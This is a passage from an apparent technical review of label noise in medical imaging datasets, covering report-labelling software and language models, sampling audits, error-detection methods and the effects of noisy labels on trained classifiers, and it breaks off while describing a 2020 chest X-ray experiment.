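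The rarest finding has the lowest noise rate but the largest share of wrong positive labels. Raising sensitivity barely reduces that share. At 2% prevalence, specificity must rise to about 98.2% for half of the positive labels to be correct, and to 99.8% for nine in ten to be correct.

CheXpert marks pneumonia as positive in 2.4% of studies, so the labeller can have wrongly marked at most about 2.5% of the studies without pneumonia. Its specificity for pneumonia must therefore be higher than in the invented example. Even so, if 1.8% of all studies were false positives, three quarters of the positive pneumonia labels would be wrong.

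### The 2025 audit of MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert

Rafferty and Rajan checked how often radiologists accept such labels. Two board-certified radiologists reviewed 120 images each from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and proposed a new label when they rejected the existing one. They rejected 58 and 49 labels in MIMIC-CXR, and 61 and 60 in CheXpert. The table gives the share of labels that each radiologist accepted.

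| Label | MIMIC-CXR, radiologist 1 | MIMIC-CXR, radiologist 2 | CheXpert, radiologist 1 | CheXpert, radiologist 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No finding | 85% | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 80% | 95% | 50% | 65% |
| Pleural effusion | 55% | 70% | 70% | 65% |
| Pneumonia | 45% | 40% | 35% | 15% |
| Pneumothorax | 30% | 40% | 20% | 40% |
| Lung cancer | 15% | 30% | 30% | 40% |

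The researchers picked 20 images for each of the six labels, so rare labels with poor accuracy count as much as "no finding", and the rates do not describe either collection as a whole. In the 35,892 MIMIC-CXR images that Rafferty and Rajan used for their other experiments, 45% of the labels are "no finding". Weighting the table by that set's mix of labels lowers the radiologists' disagreement from 48% and 41% to about 31% and 27%. These figures are still rough, because the researchers had already removed images from this set to reduce class imbalance, and with 20 images per label, a single image changes a label's rate by five percentage points.

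The lung cancer row also makes the labeller look less accurate than it is. The software's label is "lung lesion", which the researchers treated as lung cancer on a radiologist's advice. A radiologist would therefore reject the label for a benign nodule, even though the software had labelled it correctly. Some other disputes reflect ordinary variation between readers. In most images where the two radiologists disagreed, one accepted the label and the other saw nothing abnormal or could not make out the finding.

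Rafferty and Rajan then compared the disputed labels with the original reports. In MIMIC-CXR, at least one radiologist had disputed the labels of 71 images. The report supported the radiologist in 61 cases, the label in 8 and neither in 5, but these add up to 74, not 71. The radiologists rejected 58 and 49 labels, so they must have split on 35 of the 71 images, but the paper gives 24. Neither error overturns the conclusion that most of the disputed labels came from software that misread a correct report. Even if all three extra cases came from the 61, the report would support the radiologist in 58 of 71 disputes, or 82%. In CheXpert, the report supported the radiologist in 64 of 70.

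The audit's design favours that result, however, because five sixths of the images had a positive label. The audit could find many false positives but had only 20 "no finding" images per collection in which to find omissions. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography* describes a similar problem in a third collection, ChestX-ray14, whose rule-based labels were much less accurate than its makers first reported.

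### Language models as report labellers

A language model learns from examples how findings are worded, so nobody has to write a rule for each phrase. CheXbert (2020) is a small language model trained first on a rule-based labeller's output and then on radiologists' labels. In *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, Abdullah and Kim (2025) trained a more recent type of model with about 464 million parameters. They compared it with CheXbert and the rule-based labeller on 687 MIMIC-CXR reports that radiologists had labelled. Their F1 scores are weighted averages over positive, negative and uncertain answers, so they are not comparable with Irvin and colleagues' figures.

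| Finding | CheXpert rules | CheXbert | Abdullah and Kim's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.847 | 0.885 | 0.878 |
| Pneumothorax | 0.957 | 0.978 | 0.962 |
| Pleural effusion | 0.848 | 0.865 | 0.851 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.814 | 0.860 | 0.856 |
| Atelectasis (collapsed lung tissue) | 0.858 | 0.866 | 0.861 |
| Support devices | 0.804 | 0.840 | 0.861 |
| Average of all 14 | 0.886 | 0.905 | 0.901 |

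The new model outperformed the rule-based labeller but not CheXbert, possibly because of its training labels. The paper describes only 687 radiologist-labelled MIMIC-CXR reports, all used for testing, so the model probably learned from the collection's automatic labels.

Much larger models need no such training. Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, gave GPT-5.4 the reports of CT-RATE, a public collection of chest CT scans, and asked it to mark 18 findings as present or absent. Its answers matched 96.4% of the 439,812 existing labels. Measured against radiologists' labels for 100 randomly chosen reports, the average F1 was 93.8% for the existing labels, 95.1% for GPT-5.4 and 96.0% for a majority vote of three language models.

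The average gain is small, but the gain for lymphadenopathy, or enlarged lymph nodes, is large. GPT-5.4 and the existing labels agreed on only 79.4% of reports for this finding, and it accounts for nearly a third of all their disagreements. Radiologists reviewed 99 of these disagreements in which only one label fitted the report, and sided with GPT-5.4 in 91. Some of the existing positive labels seemed to rest on a passing mention of small lymph nodes, which are normal. For the other findings, the radiologists sided with GPT-5.4 in 72 of 97 disagreements and with the existing label in 25. Replacing every disputed label for those findings would add roughly one new error for every three it removed, so it is better to use the disagreements as a list of reports to check.

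Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, tested more directly where language models outperform rules. Each test item paired a report with scores from an image classifier, and the program had to decide whether the two conflicted. A language model they trained for the task was right on 98.5% of items, compared with 80.5% for a program that looked for keywords and negations. The language model's advantage came from findings that the radiologist had hedged or affirmed, and the two did about equally well on findings that the radiologist had ruled out or not mentioned. However, the answer key came from another rule-based labeller, and the language model was trained on answers made the same way, so part of its lead may come from having learned that labeller's conventions.

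Hospitals often cannot send patients' reports to an outside company, so small models that run locally remain useful. *ChestPheNoT* (2026) describes models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters that return the passage of the report behind each label, which a reviewer can check quickly. It is less clear how much the remaining label errors affect image classifiers trained on them. *Large language model-based uncertainty-adjusted label extraction for artificial intelligence model development*, a study of arm X-rays, did not compare its classifiers with ones trained on human labels, so it could not measure how much the language model's mistakes reduced their performance.

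### What better reading of reports cannot repair

Fytas and colleagues' main experiment indicates how well labels would match the images if software read the reports perfectly. Two consultant radiologists labelled 650 chest X-rays from Cambridge without seeing the reports, and labelled the reports without seeing the images. A senior radiologist settled their disagreements about the images. Of 794 findings labelled positive on the image, 59% were labelled negative in the report. Of 618 labelled positive in the report, 40% were labelled negative on the image.

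Misreading of the reports explains little of this gap, because the two radiologists agreed closely on what the reports meant, with kappas of 0.80 to 0.94 for the four most common findings. For consolidation, their kappa was 0.94, but agreement between report and image was about 0.22. Labels from a language model that read reports as well as these radiologists would show the same gap.

The image labels can also be wrong. The two radiologists who labelled the images agreed little on atelectasis, with a kappa of only 0.15. They also lacked the clinical history that the radiologists who wrote the reports had used to tell one cause of a white patch from another. In the Stanford comparison, reports mentioned an effusion in 65 studies where the image readers saw none, often because the reporting radiologist had compared the film with an earlier one and written that the fluid had decreased.

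*VisualCheXbert* is a language model trained to predict, from radiology reports, the labels that an image classifier gave the matching X-rays. With radiologists' readings of the images as the reference standard, its F1 score was 0.14 higher than that of labels based on the CheXpert labeller, and 0.12 to 0.21 higher than that of a radiologist who read the reports. This is possible because reported findings give clues about unreported ones. But each label is an informed guess based on what is typical for patients with that report, so it can't show whether a particular patient's heart was enlarged.

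### Diagnosis codes and test results

Hospital databases store diagnosis codes, test results and outcomes for each visit, and these can serve as labels without anyone having to extract them from text. Like a blank in a report, a missing code may mean that the patient did not have the disease or that nobody entered the code. Staff can also enter a code for a disease that a doctor only wanted to rule out. An outcome label such as "readmitted within 30 days" is wrong for patients who were readmitted to a different hospital.

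Yang, Triendl and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing label noise for electronic health records*, cite two studies of how common errors are in patient records. In one, 29,656 patients answered a survey about their own notes, and one in five reported a mistake. Only 22% of the invited patients replied, and those who had found an error may have been more likely to reply. The other study reviewed 882 hospital records and found 1,256 errors, of which 23% concerned national codes and 9% were clinical. Neither study gives the noise rate for a particular diagnosis, which a team has to estimate from its own records.

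Labels taken from test results can also include many false positives when a condition is rare, although they look more objective. Yang and colleagues trained models to recognise COVID-19 from blood tests and vital signs, using PCR swab results as labels. They cite a sensitivity of 80% to 90% for the swab and a specificity of 98% to 100%. Their training data from Portsmouth had 1,182 positive labels among 22,737 hospital visits. If every patient had a swab and its specificity was 98%, about 440 of those positive labels, or 37%, would be false. If its specificity was 100%, none would be. The uncertainty in specificity therefore matters more for the positive labels than the uncertainty in sensitivity. Missed infections would account for at most about 300 of the more than 21,000 negative labels.

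For Oxford, the researchers used 91,970 visits from before the pandemic as negative cases. These labels are almost certainly correct, because the patients cannot have had COVID-19. But a model trained on such data may learn to tell the two periods apart by something other than the disease, such as the season or a change in laboratory equipment.

### Pseudo-labels

A pseudo-label is a model's prediction used as a training label. Irvin and colleagues tried this on CheXpert's uncertain labels. They trained a classifier without those labels, replaced each one with the classifier's predicted probability, and trained again. They compared the results on 200 radiologist-labelled studies by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

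| Treatment of uncertain labels | AUC, atelectasis | AUC, consolidation |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore them | 0.818 | 0.938 |
| Replace them with pseudo-labels | 0.833 | 0.939 |
| Count them as positive | 0.858 | 0.899 |
| Count them as negative | 0.811 | 0.932 |

The pseudo-labels changed little, and the confidence intervals for atelectasis extend about 0.05 to 0.06 either way. The small change is unsurprising because the classifier had no information beyond the labels it had already learned from. Yang and colleagues warn that errors in the initial labels can spread through pseudo-labels and the model can become overconfident about them.

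Pseudo-labels can add information when they come from a more capable model. *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation* (2025) describes a labeller built this way. A large language model labelled the reports, and the researchers cleaned its output with rules and trained a much smaller model on the cleaned labels. The small model needs little compute, but it also learns the large model's mistakes, so a team still needs some reports labelled by people.

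### Crowdsourced labels

Crowdsourcing means collecting several cheap labels per case, often from people without medical training, and combining them. It suits tasks that a layperson can learn, such as outlining a clearly visible structure, better than diagnosis. A majority vote treats all annotators as equally good. The Dawid–Skene method instead estimates a transition matrix for each annotator. It starts from the majority vote, uses that as a provisional truth to estimate each annotator's matrix, recalculates the probable true labels from the matrices, and repeats until the numbers settle. The probability that the true class is $k$, given labels $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_R$ from $R$ annotators, is

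$$P(k \mid \ell_1, \dots, \ell_R) \propto \pi_k \prod_{r=1}^{R} T^{(r)}_{k,\ell_r}$$

where $\pi_k$ is how common class $k$ is and $T^{(r)}$ is the matrix of annotator $r$. Suppose 10% of cases have a finding. Annotator A has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and the more cautious annotator B has 60% and 99%. If only A marks the finding, the probability that it is there is 29%. If only B marks it, the probability is 43%, although B misses far more cases. If both mark it, the probability is 98%.

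The formula assumes that annotators make their mistakes independently, which is false when an ambiguous image misleads them all. The method also needs enough annotators per case. Fytas and colleagues used it to merge the labels of their two radiologists and compared the result with the senior radiologist's decisions. Kappa was 0.23 for atelectasis and 0.60 for consolidation, while a rule that accepted a finding if either radiologist had marked it reached about 0.90 on both. The senior radiologist presumably tended to agree with whoever had marked a finding, and the algorithm could hardly learn this from two labels per case.

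### One label for two eyes or a whole scan

A diagnosis that is correct for a patient can be wrong for an individual image. ODIR-5K, a public collection of retinal photographs, has a picture of each eye but records diseases such as glaucoma per patient. *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (Ullah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) reports that most published work on the collection copies the patient's diagnoses to both eyes or uses a simplified file that keeps only one diagnosis per eye. Of the diagnoses recorded in 3,332 patients, 52.8% affected only one eye. Copying therefore makes about 26% of the positive eye labels false, since every 100 diagnoses produce 200 positive labels, about 53 of them for an eye without the disease.

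The correct labels could still be recovered from the short keywords that clinicians had written for each eye. Ullah and colleagues sorted all 94 keyword phrases into diseases, normal findings and remarks about image quality, and built new labels from them. The average AUC of one network rose from 0.884 with copied labels to 0.911 with eye-specific ones, and for hypertensive retinopathy (damage from high blood pressure) it rose from 0.748 to 0.900. The eye-specific labels also improved results on a separate collection of photographs, so the gain did not come only from a better match to the keywords.

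Scans with many slices have the same problem on a larger scale. If a lung nodule appears on 10 of a CT scan's 300 slices and a team copies the label "nodule" to every slice, 290 of the labels are false positives. Few scans come with keywords for each slice. Without them, a team can apply the label to the whole scan, for example by comparing it only with the network's highest probability for any slice.

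## How to measure the error in a dataset's labels

A dataset's error rate cannot be taken from other datasets, so a team has to measure its own by having people re-read a random sample of cases. The re-reading gives the noise rate and the transition matrix. A model can then search the rest of the dataset for labels that look wrong. This finds errors with much less reading, but it cannot replace the random sample because it does not show how many errors it missed.

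### Re-reading a random sample

The audit team starts by writing down what the label means, in enough detail to settle borderline cases. Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, compared the original labels of 26,684 chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14 with labels that radiologists later gave for "pneumonia-like opacity". For 12,539 of them (47%), the original label was "consolidation" or "infiltration", and the researchers could not tell whether that should count as pneumonia-like. Without a written definition, the team would count such differences in meaning as errors.

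The next step is to draw the sample. The number of cases depends on the expected noise rate $p$ and the margin of error $d$ that the team will accept, with 95% confidence:

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{3.84 \times 0.10 \times 0.90}{0.03^2} \approx 385$$

A sample of about 385 cases is enough to estimate a 10% noise rate to within 3 percentage points, whether the dataset holds 10,000 cases or a million. Halving the margin to 1.5 points requires four times as many cases. This calculation assumes independent cases, so the team should draw only one image per patient.

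A single random sample may contain too few cases of a rare class to estimate its error rate precisely. In Bernhardt and colleagues' data, only 808 images had the original label "pneumonia", and a random sample of 385 images would include about 12 of them. If 6 of the 12 were wrong, the 95% interval for that class would run from 25% to 75%. The team should therefore draw a separate random sample from each recorded class. With 100 cases from a class, the margin of error is at most about 10 percentage points either way. Error rates can also differ greatly between classes. The radiologists who later labelled the images found no pneumonia-like opacity in 55% of those originally labelled "pneumonia", and found one in 8% of those labelled "no finding".

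Readers then label the sampled cases without seeing the original labels, with the classes shuffled together so that they cannot guess the labels. In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) instead showed crowd workers with medical knowledge a skin photograph and its recorded diagnosis, and asked whether the label was clearly wrong. This method suits a search for obvious errors, and it gave an error rate of 32%. But a reader who sees a plausible diagnosis may accept it without considering others, and the researchers note that labelling the images afresh gives markedly different results.

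The re-readers also make mistakes, which usually inflate the estimate. If 10% of the labels in a two-class dataset are wrong and the re-readers independently err on 3% of cases, they will disagree with 12.4% of the labels. Using two readers per case, with a third to settle disagreements, reduces this problem, as does better evidence such as a biopsy. Statistical models of reader accuracy can correct for part of the remaining error.

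### From the audit to a transition matrix

Suppose the team with 10,000 chest X-rays re-reads 200 images recorded as pneumonia and 400 recorded as no pneumonia. The results here are invented.

| Recorded label | Images in dataset | Re-read | Found wrong | Share wrong (95% interval) | Estimated errors in dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 1,250 | 200 | 72 | 36% (30–43%) | 450 |
| No pneumonia | 8,750 | 400 | 9 | 2.3% (1.2–4.2%) | 197 |

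The readers found 81 errors in 600 images, or 13.5%, which overstates the noise rate because the team over-sampled the rare class. Scaling each class back to its real size gives 647 errors in 10,000 images, or 6.5%, with an interval of about 5% to 8%.

The table gives the probability that a recorded label is wrong. A transition matrix gives the probability of each recorded label for a given true state, so the team has to regroup the images by true state. An estimated 800 pneumonias are labeled correctly and 197 incorrectly, so the labels miss 20% of the 997 pneumonias. Similarly, 450 of about 9,000 healthy patients, or 5%, are labeled as having pneumonia.

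The 20% estimate is very uncertain because it is based on only nine images. If the share of wrong "no pneumonia" labels were at the low end of its interval, the dataset would miss 12% of pneumonias, and at the high end it would miss 32%. To narrow this range, the team has to re-read more images labeled "no pneumonia", even though few of those labels are wrong.

Outlines need more than one error rate. A second reader outlines the lesions in the sampled images again without seeing the first outlines, and the team counts missed lesions, false lesions and misplaced edges separately. In *Active Label Cleaning for Reliable Detection of Electron Dense Deposits* (Tan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), medical students who boxed immune deposits on kidney images also made the less obvious error of drawing one box around several deposits with blurred edges.

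### Searching for suspect labels with a model

A search for label errors scores each case by how strongly a model's prediction conflicts with its label, then flags the cases above a threshold. Pickler, Kamassury and Silva (2025), in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*, note that the score can come from a model that trained on the case or from one that did not. Scoring with a model that did not train on the case requires cross-validation, in which the team splits the data into, say, five parts and trains five models, each of which scores the part it did not see.

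The small-loss criterion treats cases with a low loss as correctly labelled and cases with a high loss as suspect. A network usually memorises wrong labels late, so mislabelled cases have a high loss early in training. The loss at a single epoch is unreliable, so most versions follow it over time. Zhang, Shou and colleagues (2026), in *An automated method of identifying incorrectly labelled images*, recorded each image's loss over eight epochs and used a clustering program to split the loss curves into two groups. The program always returns two groups, even if every label is correct. Werner, Oexle and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Mislabel Detection for Video Capsule Endoscopy Data*, instead fitted three bell curves to the losses, for correct, difficult and wrong labels, and calculated how likely each image was to belong to the curve with the highest losses.

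Another signal is the model's uncertainty, often measured by the entropy of its probabilities, $H = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is highest when the model finds all classes equally likely. Entropy ignores the recorded label, so a model that is 99% sure of pneumonia has low entropy even if the label reads "no pneumonia", which is the most suspicious combination. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On Revisiting Entropy for Identifying Mislabeled Images*, therefore give the entropy a plus sign when the model's prediction matches the label and a minus sign when it does not, and add up the values over all epochs. To set a threshold, they relabel some randomly chosen images with a made-up class and flag every image that scores below the average of these deliberate errors. They acknowledge that this rule is partly heuristic.

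Confident learning, introduced in *Confident Learning* (2019), sets a separate threshold for each class. For pneumonia, the threshold is the model's average predicted probability of pneumonia across the images recorded as pneumonia. Any image whose predicted probability of pneumonia reaches that threshold counts as a confident pneumonia, whatever its recorded label.

| Image | Recorded label | Probability of pneumonia | Probability of no pneumonia | Confident class |
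|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pneumonia | 0.95 | 0.05 | Pneumonia |
| B | Pneumonia | 0.80 | 0.20 | Pneumonia |
| C | Pneumonia | 0.65 | 0.35 | Pneumonia |
| D | Pneumonia | 0.10 | 0.90 | No pneumonia: suspect |
| E | No pneumonia | 0.05 | 0.95 | No pneumonia |
| F | No pneumonia | 0.15 | 0.85 | No pneumonia |
| G | No pneumonia | 0.40 | 0.60 | Neither |
| H | No pneumonia | 0.70 | 0.30 | Pneumonia: suspect |

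The thresholds are 0.625 for pneumonia (the average for A to D) and 0.675 for no pneumonia (the average for E to H). The method flags D and H as possible label errors and leaves out G, which reaches neither threshold. That makes one possible error among the four images recorded as pneumonia and one among the three counted images recorded as no pneumonia. Scaling the second group from three images to four raises its count to 1.33 errors, so the estimated total is 2.33 errors in eight images, or 29%. The method estimates a noise rate and a transition matrix without anyone re-reading the images, but the accuracy of these estimates depends on the model's probabilities.

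Influence scores measure how each training case affects the model. A wrongly labelled case usually helps the model predict only that case's own label, because the details the model memorises to fit it do not carry over to other patients. Wei and colleagues describe a study of spinal narrowing that used this effect, scoring each scan by how the model's errors change when the scan is in or out of the training set. Chen, Ramanathan and colleagues (2024) use a related idea in *Detecting noisy labels with repeated cross-validations*. They repeat cross-validation many times and flag the cases that keep turning up in the parts of the data where the model does badly. On a large collection of prostate biopsies, even the faster version of their method took 40.6 hours on one graphics processor.

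Clustering compares each case with its neighbours. The network turns every image into a list of numbers, called features, and similar images get similar lists. An image labelled "benign" is suspect if its neighbours are labelled "melanoma". *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) fits a bell-shaped distribution to each class's features and flags an image if it is more than twice as likely under the other class as under its own. *Reliability-enhanced data cleaning in biomedical machine learning using inductive conformal prediction* (Zhan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of checked cases, which a team that has done the audit already has, to judge how unusual a case would be under each possible label.

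| Search | What it needs | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Small loss | One ordinary training run, with every case's loss saved at each epoch | How high a loss is suspect, and which epochs count |
| Uncertainty | Predicted probabilities | Where to cut off the entropy |
| Confident learning | Cross-validation and trustworthy probabilities | Whether its automatic thresholds are too strict |
| Influence | Many training runs, or a way to approximate them | How many of the top-ranked cases to check |
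| Clustering | Features that separate the diagnoses | How many groups or neighbours to use, and how far is too far |

The audit helps with the last column, because a team that knows its noise rate is 6.5% can begin by flagging the 6.5% of cases with the highest scores. Pickler and colleagues compared the methods this way on everyday images and tabular data. No method was best in every case, but the most reliable one averaged the model's probabilities over all training epochs, then subtracted the recorded class's average from the highest average among the other classes.

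### How well the searches work on medical data

Most tests of a search for label errors plant errors in a dataset with trusted labels and count how many the search finds. Zhang and colleagues flipped the labels of 648 of 10,788 retinal photographs (6%). Their search flagged 980 images, of which 488 had planted errors (75% of those planted) and 492 had correct labels.

Werner and colleagues deliberately added label errors to 47,238 frames from capsule endoscopy, in which a patient swallows a pill-sized camera. They put the errors mainly in frames that were hard for a model.

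| Planted errors | Found | Correct frames also removed | Share of all flagged frames that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 471 (1%) | 456 | 916 | 33% |
| 2,360 (5%) | 2,262 | 975 | 70% |
| 4,722 (10%) | 4,355 | 991 | 81% |

The search found at least 92% of the errors at every noise rate, but with 1% noise it removed two correctly labeled frames for every mislabeled one. The number of false alarms stayed near 1,000, so a flag is less likely to be correct in a dataset with fewer errors.

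Chaudhry and colleagues deliberately mislabelled 5% of the images in four small medical datasets and compared their own method with confident learning. The figures below are averages over three runs with one pretrained network.

| Collection | Confident learning: errors found | Confident learning: flags that were right | Their method: errors found | Their method: flags that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
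| Chest X-rays | 42% | 94% | 85% | 84% |
| Breast ultrasound | 0% | 0% | 7% | 29% |
| Retinal photographs | 14% | 26% | 47% | 32% |
| Blood cells | 29% | 100% | 91% | 96% |

Confident learning was too strict. The labels it flagged on X-rays and blood cells were nearly always wrong, but it missed most of the errors. Neither method worked on the breast images, which had only 546 training cases. The new method's advantage shrank when the networks were trained from scratch, so it depends partly on good pretrained features.

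Error-detection methods are harder to test on real errors than on planted ones, because someone has to establish which labels are wrong. Li and colleagues did this for part of CheXpert's test set by comparing labels taken from reports with the majority vote of five radiologists. Their signed-entropy method reached an F1 score of 0.84, and confident learning reached 0.69. On skin images with 10% planted errors, the same two methods reached 0.48 and 0.38. These scores are not comparable with the CheXpert scores, since F1 rises with the noise rate. A method that flagged every image would score 0.18 at 10% noise and 0.67 at 50%.

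The searches did much worse on Gröger and colleagues' skin photographs, which also have real errors. Confident learning had an AUC of 0.48, where guessing gives 0.5, and the best method, which the same group had developed earlier, had 0.58. The collection has 16,577 images across 114 diagnoses, so a model has few examples of each disease from which to learn what a correct label looks like. The answer key consists of errors that crowd workers considered clear, and a model might rank other real errors higher.

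Werner and colleagues had three gastroenterologists review 100 frames drawn from the 500 most suspicious in a collection of 3.5 million. At least two of the three rejected 29 of the 30 "abnormal" labels but only 49 of the 70 "normal" ones, or 78 of the 100 overall. This 78% rate applies only to the top 500 frames. Werner and colleagues went on to remove 167,709 frames and change the labels of 31,650 others. Most of those ranked far below the top 500, where flags are likely to be less reliable.

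### Hard cases that look like errors

An unusual pneumonia with a correct label can get the same score as a healthy lung with a wrong one. If the model gives the recorded label a probability of 0.1, the loss is 2.3 for both. Li and colleagues show a correctly labelled mole and another mislabelled as melanoma whose entropy curves are almost identical throughout training. Their signed version of entropy separates such pairs better, because the model's predictions usually come to match a correct label late in training but continue to differ from a wrong one. It raised F1 from 0.35 to 0.48 on skin images with 10% of labels changed to diagnoses that a model tends to confuse with the original ones. In *Efficient automated error detection in medical data using deep-learning and label-clustering*, Nguyen, Diakiw and colleagues (2023) use a score whose middle range marks unclear cases and whose top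 range marks errors. They report up to 85% accuracy on planted errors, but one of their two accuracy measures is the share of flagged labels that are wrong, which ignores missed errors.

*Differences Between Hard and Noisy-labeled Samples* (2023) reports that, in controlled tests on general images, existing methods could remove wrong labels or keep hard cases, but not both. The best approach combined how often the model classified an image correctly during training with the image's distance from the centre of its class.

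Rare cases are the most likely to be flagged wrongly, since the model has seen few like them. Chaudhry and colleagues argue that keeping a wrong label often does more damage than deleting a correct case, especially in a large dataset with many similar images. That is reasonable for common presentations, but if a dataset has only 20 images of a rare tumour, deleting 10 may leave the model unable to recognise it. *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise* (2021) warns that cleaning can also fail on rare cases because most of their few labels may be wrong, and recommends collecting several labels for each case instead. A reader should therefore review a flagged rare case before it is deleted.

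Searches also miss errors that follow a consistent pattern, such as those that arise when reports leave out a finding. The model learns the pattern and gives those labels a low loss, so only the random sample will reveal them.

### Which cases to re-read first

Even a modest search for label errors can greatly reduce the number of images that need re-reading. Zhang and colleagues' list of 980 suspect images contained 488 of the planted errors, whereas re-reading 980 images at random would have found about 59. Correcting the errors they found lowered the noise rate from 6% to 1.5%. The retrained model classified 8 more of 1,400 test images correctly, a gain so small that it could be due to chance.

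Readers disagree more on ambiguous cases, so those cases use up more of the budget. Bernhardt and colleagues simulated a process in which readers label an image until one answer has a majority, and they ranked the images by loss minus entropy:

$$\text{priority} = -\log p_{\text{recorded}} - H$$

Suppose two skin lesions are both labelled as moles, and a model gives "mole" a probability of 0.05 for each. For the first lesion, it gives melanoma 0.90 and a third diagnosis 0.05. For the second, it gives melanoma and the third diagnosis 0.475 each. Both labels have a loss of 3.0, but subtracting the entropy of the model's prediction gives scores of 2.6 and 2.1. Reviewers therefore check the first lesion, which looks clearly mislabelled, before the ambiguous second one.

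With only two classes, the entropy term makes almost no difference. If the model gives the class opposite to the label a probability $q$, the formula reduces to $q\log\frac{q}{1-q}$. This rises with $q$ for every case that is at all suspicious, so it ranks suspicious cases in the same order as the loss does. Bernhardt and colleagues found little benefit from entropy on their two-class X-rays and left it out. On those X-rays, using a standard network to choose which cases to re-read brought the labels to 90% correct with a third of the re-reads that random selection needed. However, 87% of the labels were already correct at the start, and the researchers had added some of the errors at random, which are easier to find than clinical errors.

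Later methods refine the ranking. *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks* (2024) retrains the model after each round of re-reading, so the next round uses the corrections. *ActiveLab* (2023) takes into account how many labels each case already has and how good the annotators are, and it outperformed Bernhardt and colleagues' ranking in re-labelling tests.

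Tan and colleagues measured the savings in expert time on kidney images. Five medical students drew boxes around the immune deposits in 747 training images, and senior pathologists then relabelled 200 of them. The first 40 were chosen at random, and the other 160 were those where the students' boxes conflicted most with two models trained on the pathologists' corrections. The models then fixed the simpler errors in the remaining images, and the pathologists reviewed the rest. Performance is a score from 0 to 100 for finding the deposits, and cost is calculated by pricing a pathologist's label at ten times a student's.

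| Training labels | Detection score | Cost, relative to pathologists labelling everything |
|---|---|---|
| Students only | 48.4 | 3.5% |
| Pathologists correct images chosen at random, then the same clean-up | 64.1 | 31.7% |
| Pathologists correct the most conflicting images, then the same clean-up | 67.2 | 26.7% |
| Pathologists label everything | 70.1 | 100% |

The selected images gave 96% of the full score for about a quarter of the cost. But most of the improvement came from the pathologists' corrections and the clean-up, since random selection achieved 15.7 of the 18.8 points gained over the students' labels. A team that can't build a ranking can still get much of the benefit by selecting images at random.

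After a prioritised re-read, the team needs another random sample, drawn from the cases the search did not flag. Zhang and colleagues' search left 160 errors among 9,808 unflagged images, or 1.6%. A random sample of 385 unflagged images would contain about six errors, which would put the remaining noise rate between roughly 0.7% and 3.4%.

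## What label errors do to the trained model

Even after cleaning, 1% or 2% of a dataset's labels may be wrong, and published experiments disagree about whether that matters. In one, networks learned to read handwritten digits from labels that were nearly all wrong. In another, a chest X-ray classifier lost much of its accuracy after researchers flipped 2% of its training labels. Wei and colleagues cite the X-ray result in their review and conclude that label noise does considerable harm, particularly in small datasets. The results conflict because the experiments differ in the amount of data, the number of classes and the kind of error, and because the X-ray result is itself doubtful.

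### Learning from mostly wrong labels

Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, kept a fixed set of correctly labelled images and added copies with random labels. With 100 randomly labelled digits for every correctly labelled one, only about 11 in 101 labels were right, close to the 1 in 10 expected from guessing, but the trained network still classified over 90% of test digits correctly. On small colour photographs in ten classes, a larger network reached 85% accuracy with ten random labels for every correct one.

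Random errors do little harm here because they scatter. The wrong labels on pictures of a seven spread over nine other digits, so none of those digits is as common as the right answer. If a share $\epsilon$ of labels is wrong and the errors spread evenly over the other $K-1$ classes, the right label stays the most common as long as

$$1-\epsilon > \frac{\epsilon}{K-1}, \quad\text{or}\quad \epsilon < \frac{K-1}{K}$$

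When label errors are spread evenly across the wrong classes, the correct label remains the most common one until the error rate reaches 90% for ten classes or 50% for two. If every error goes to the same lookalike diagnosis, the limit is 50% for any number of classes. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that, below the limit for evenly spread errors, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy without any noise-handling method as the amount of data grows without bound.

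Hospital datasets are far from that. Khanal, Bhattarai and colleagues (2024), in *How does self-supervised pretraining improve robustness against noisy labels*, trained networks on five medical image collections and found that performance deteriorated well before the theoretical limit. They suspect that wrong labels damage the features the network learns, which are treated as given in the theory. Rolnick and colleagues also needed more correct labels as the noise rose. To reach 90% accuracy on digits, they needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty. Their experiment was also easier than a hospital's situation, because they never removed a correct label, whereas every wrong label in a hospital dataset of fixed size replaces a correct one. They found that losing correct labels does more damage than adding wrong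 ones.

If a share $\epsilon$ of labels in a two-class task is flipped at random, the average signal in the labels is multiplied by $1-2\epsilon$, while the random variation between cases stays about the same. The model then needs roughly $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$ times as many cases to learn equally well. That is 1.09 times as many at 2% noise, 1.6 times at 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%. A large dataset can make up for the lower noise levels, but hardly any dataset is large enough to make up for 40%.

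### The 2020 chest X-ray experiment

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Robustness of Convolutional Neural Networks in Labeling Noise*, doubted that results on tiny pictures of digits would carry over to X-rays. They collected 15,783 chest films from two South Korean hospitals, 7,103 normal and 8,680 abnormal. They confirmed each film's label against the patient's nearest CT scan, and a chest radiologist with more than 20 years' experience re-evaluated the film, so the labels were unusually reliable. They then drew samples of the same size from the software-labelled collections ChestX-ray14 and CheXpert. In each dataset they flipped between 1% and 32% of the training labels, left the validation and test labels unchanged, and trained a 121-layer network to tell normal from abnormal films.

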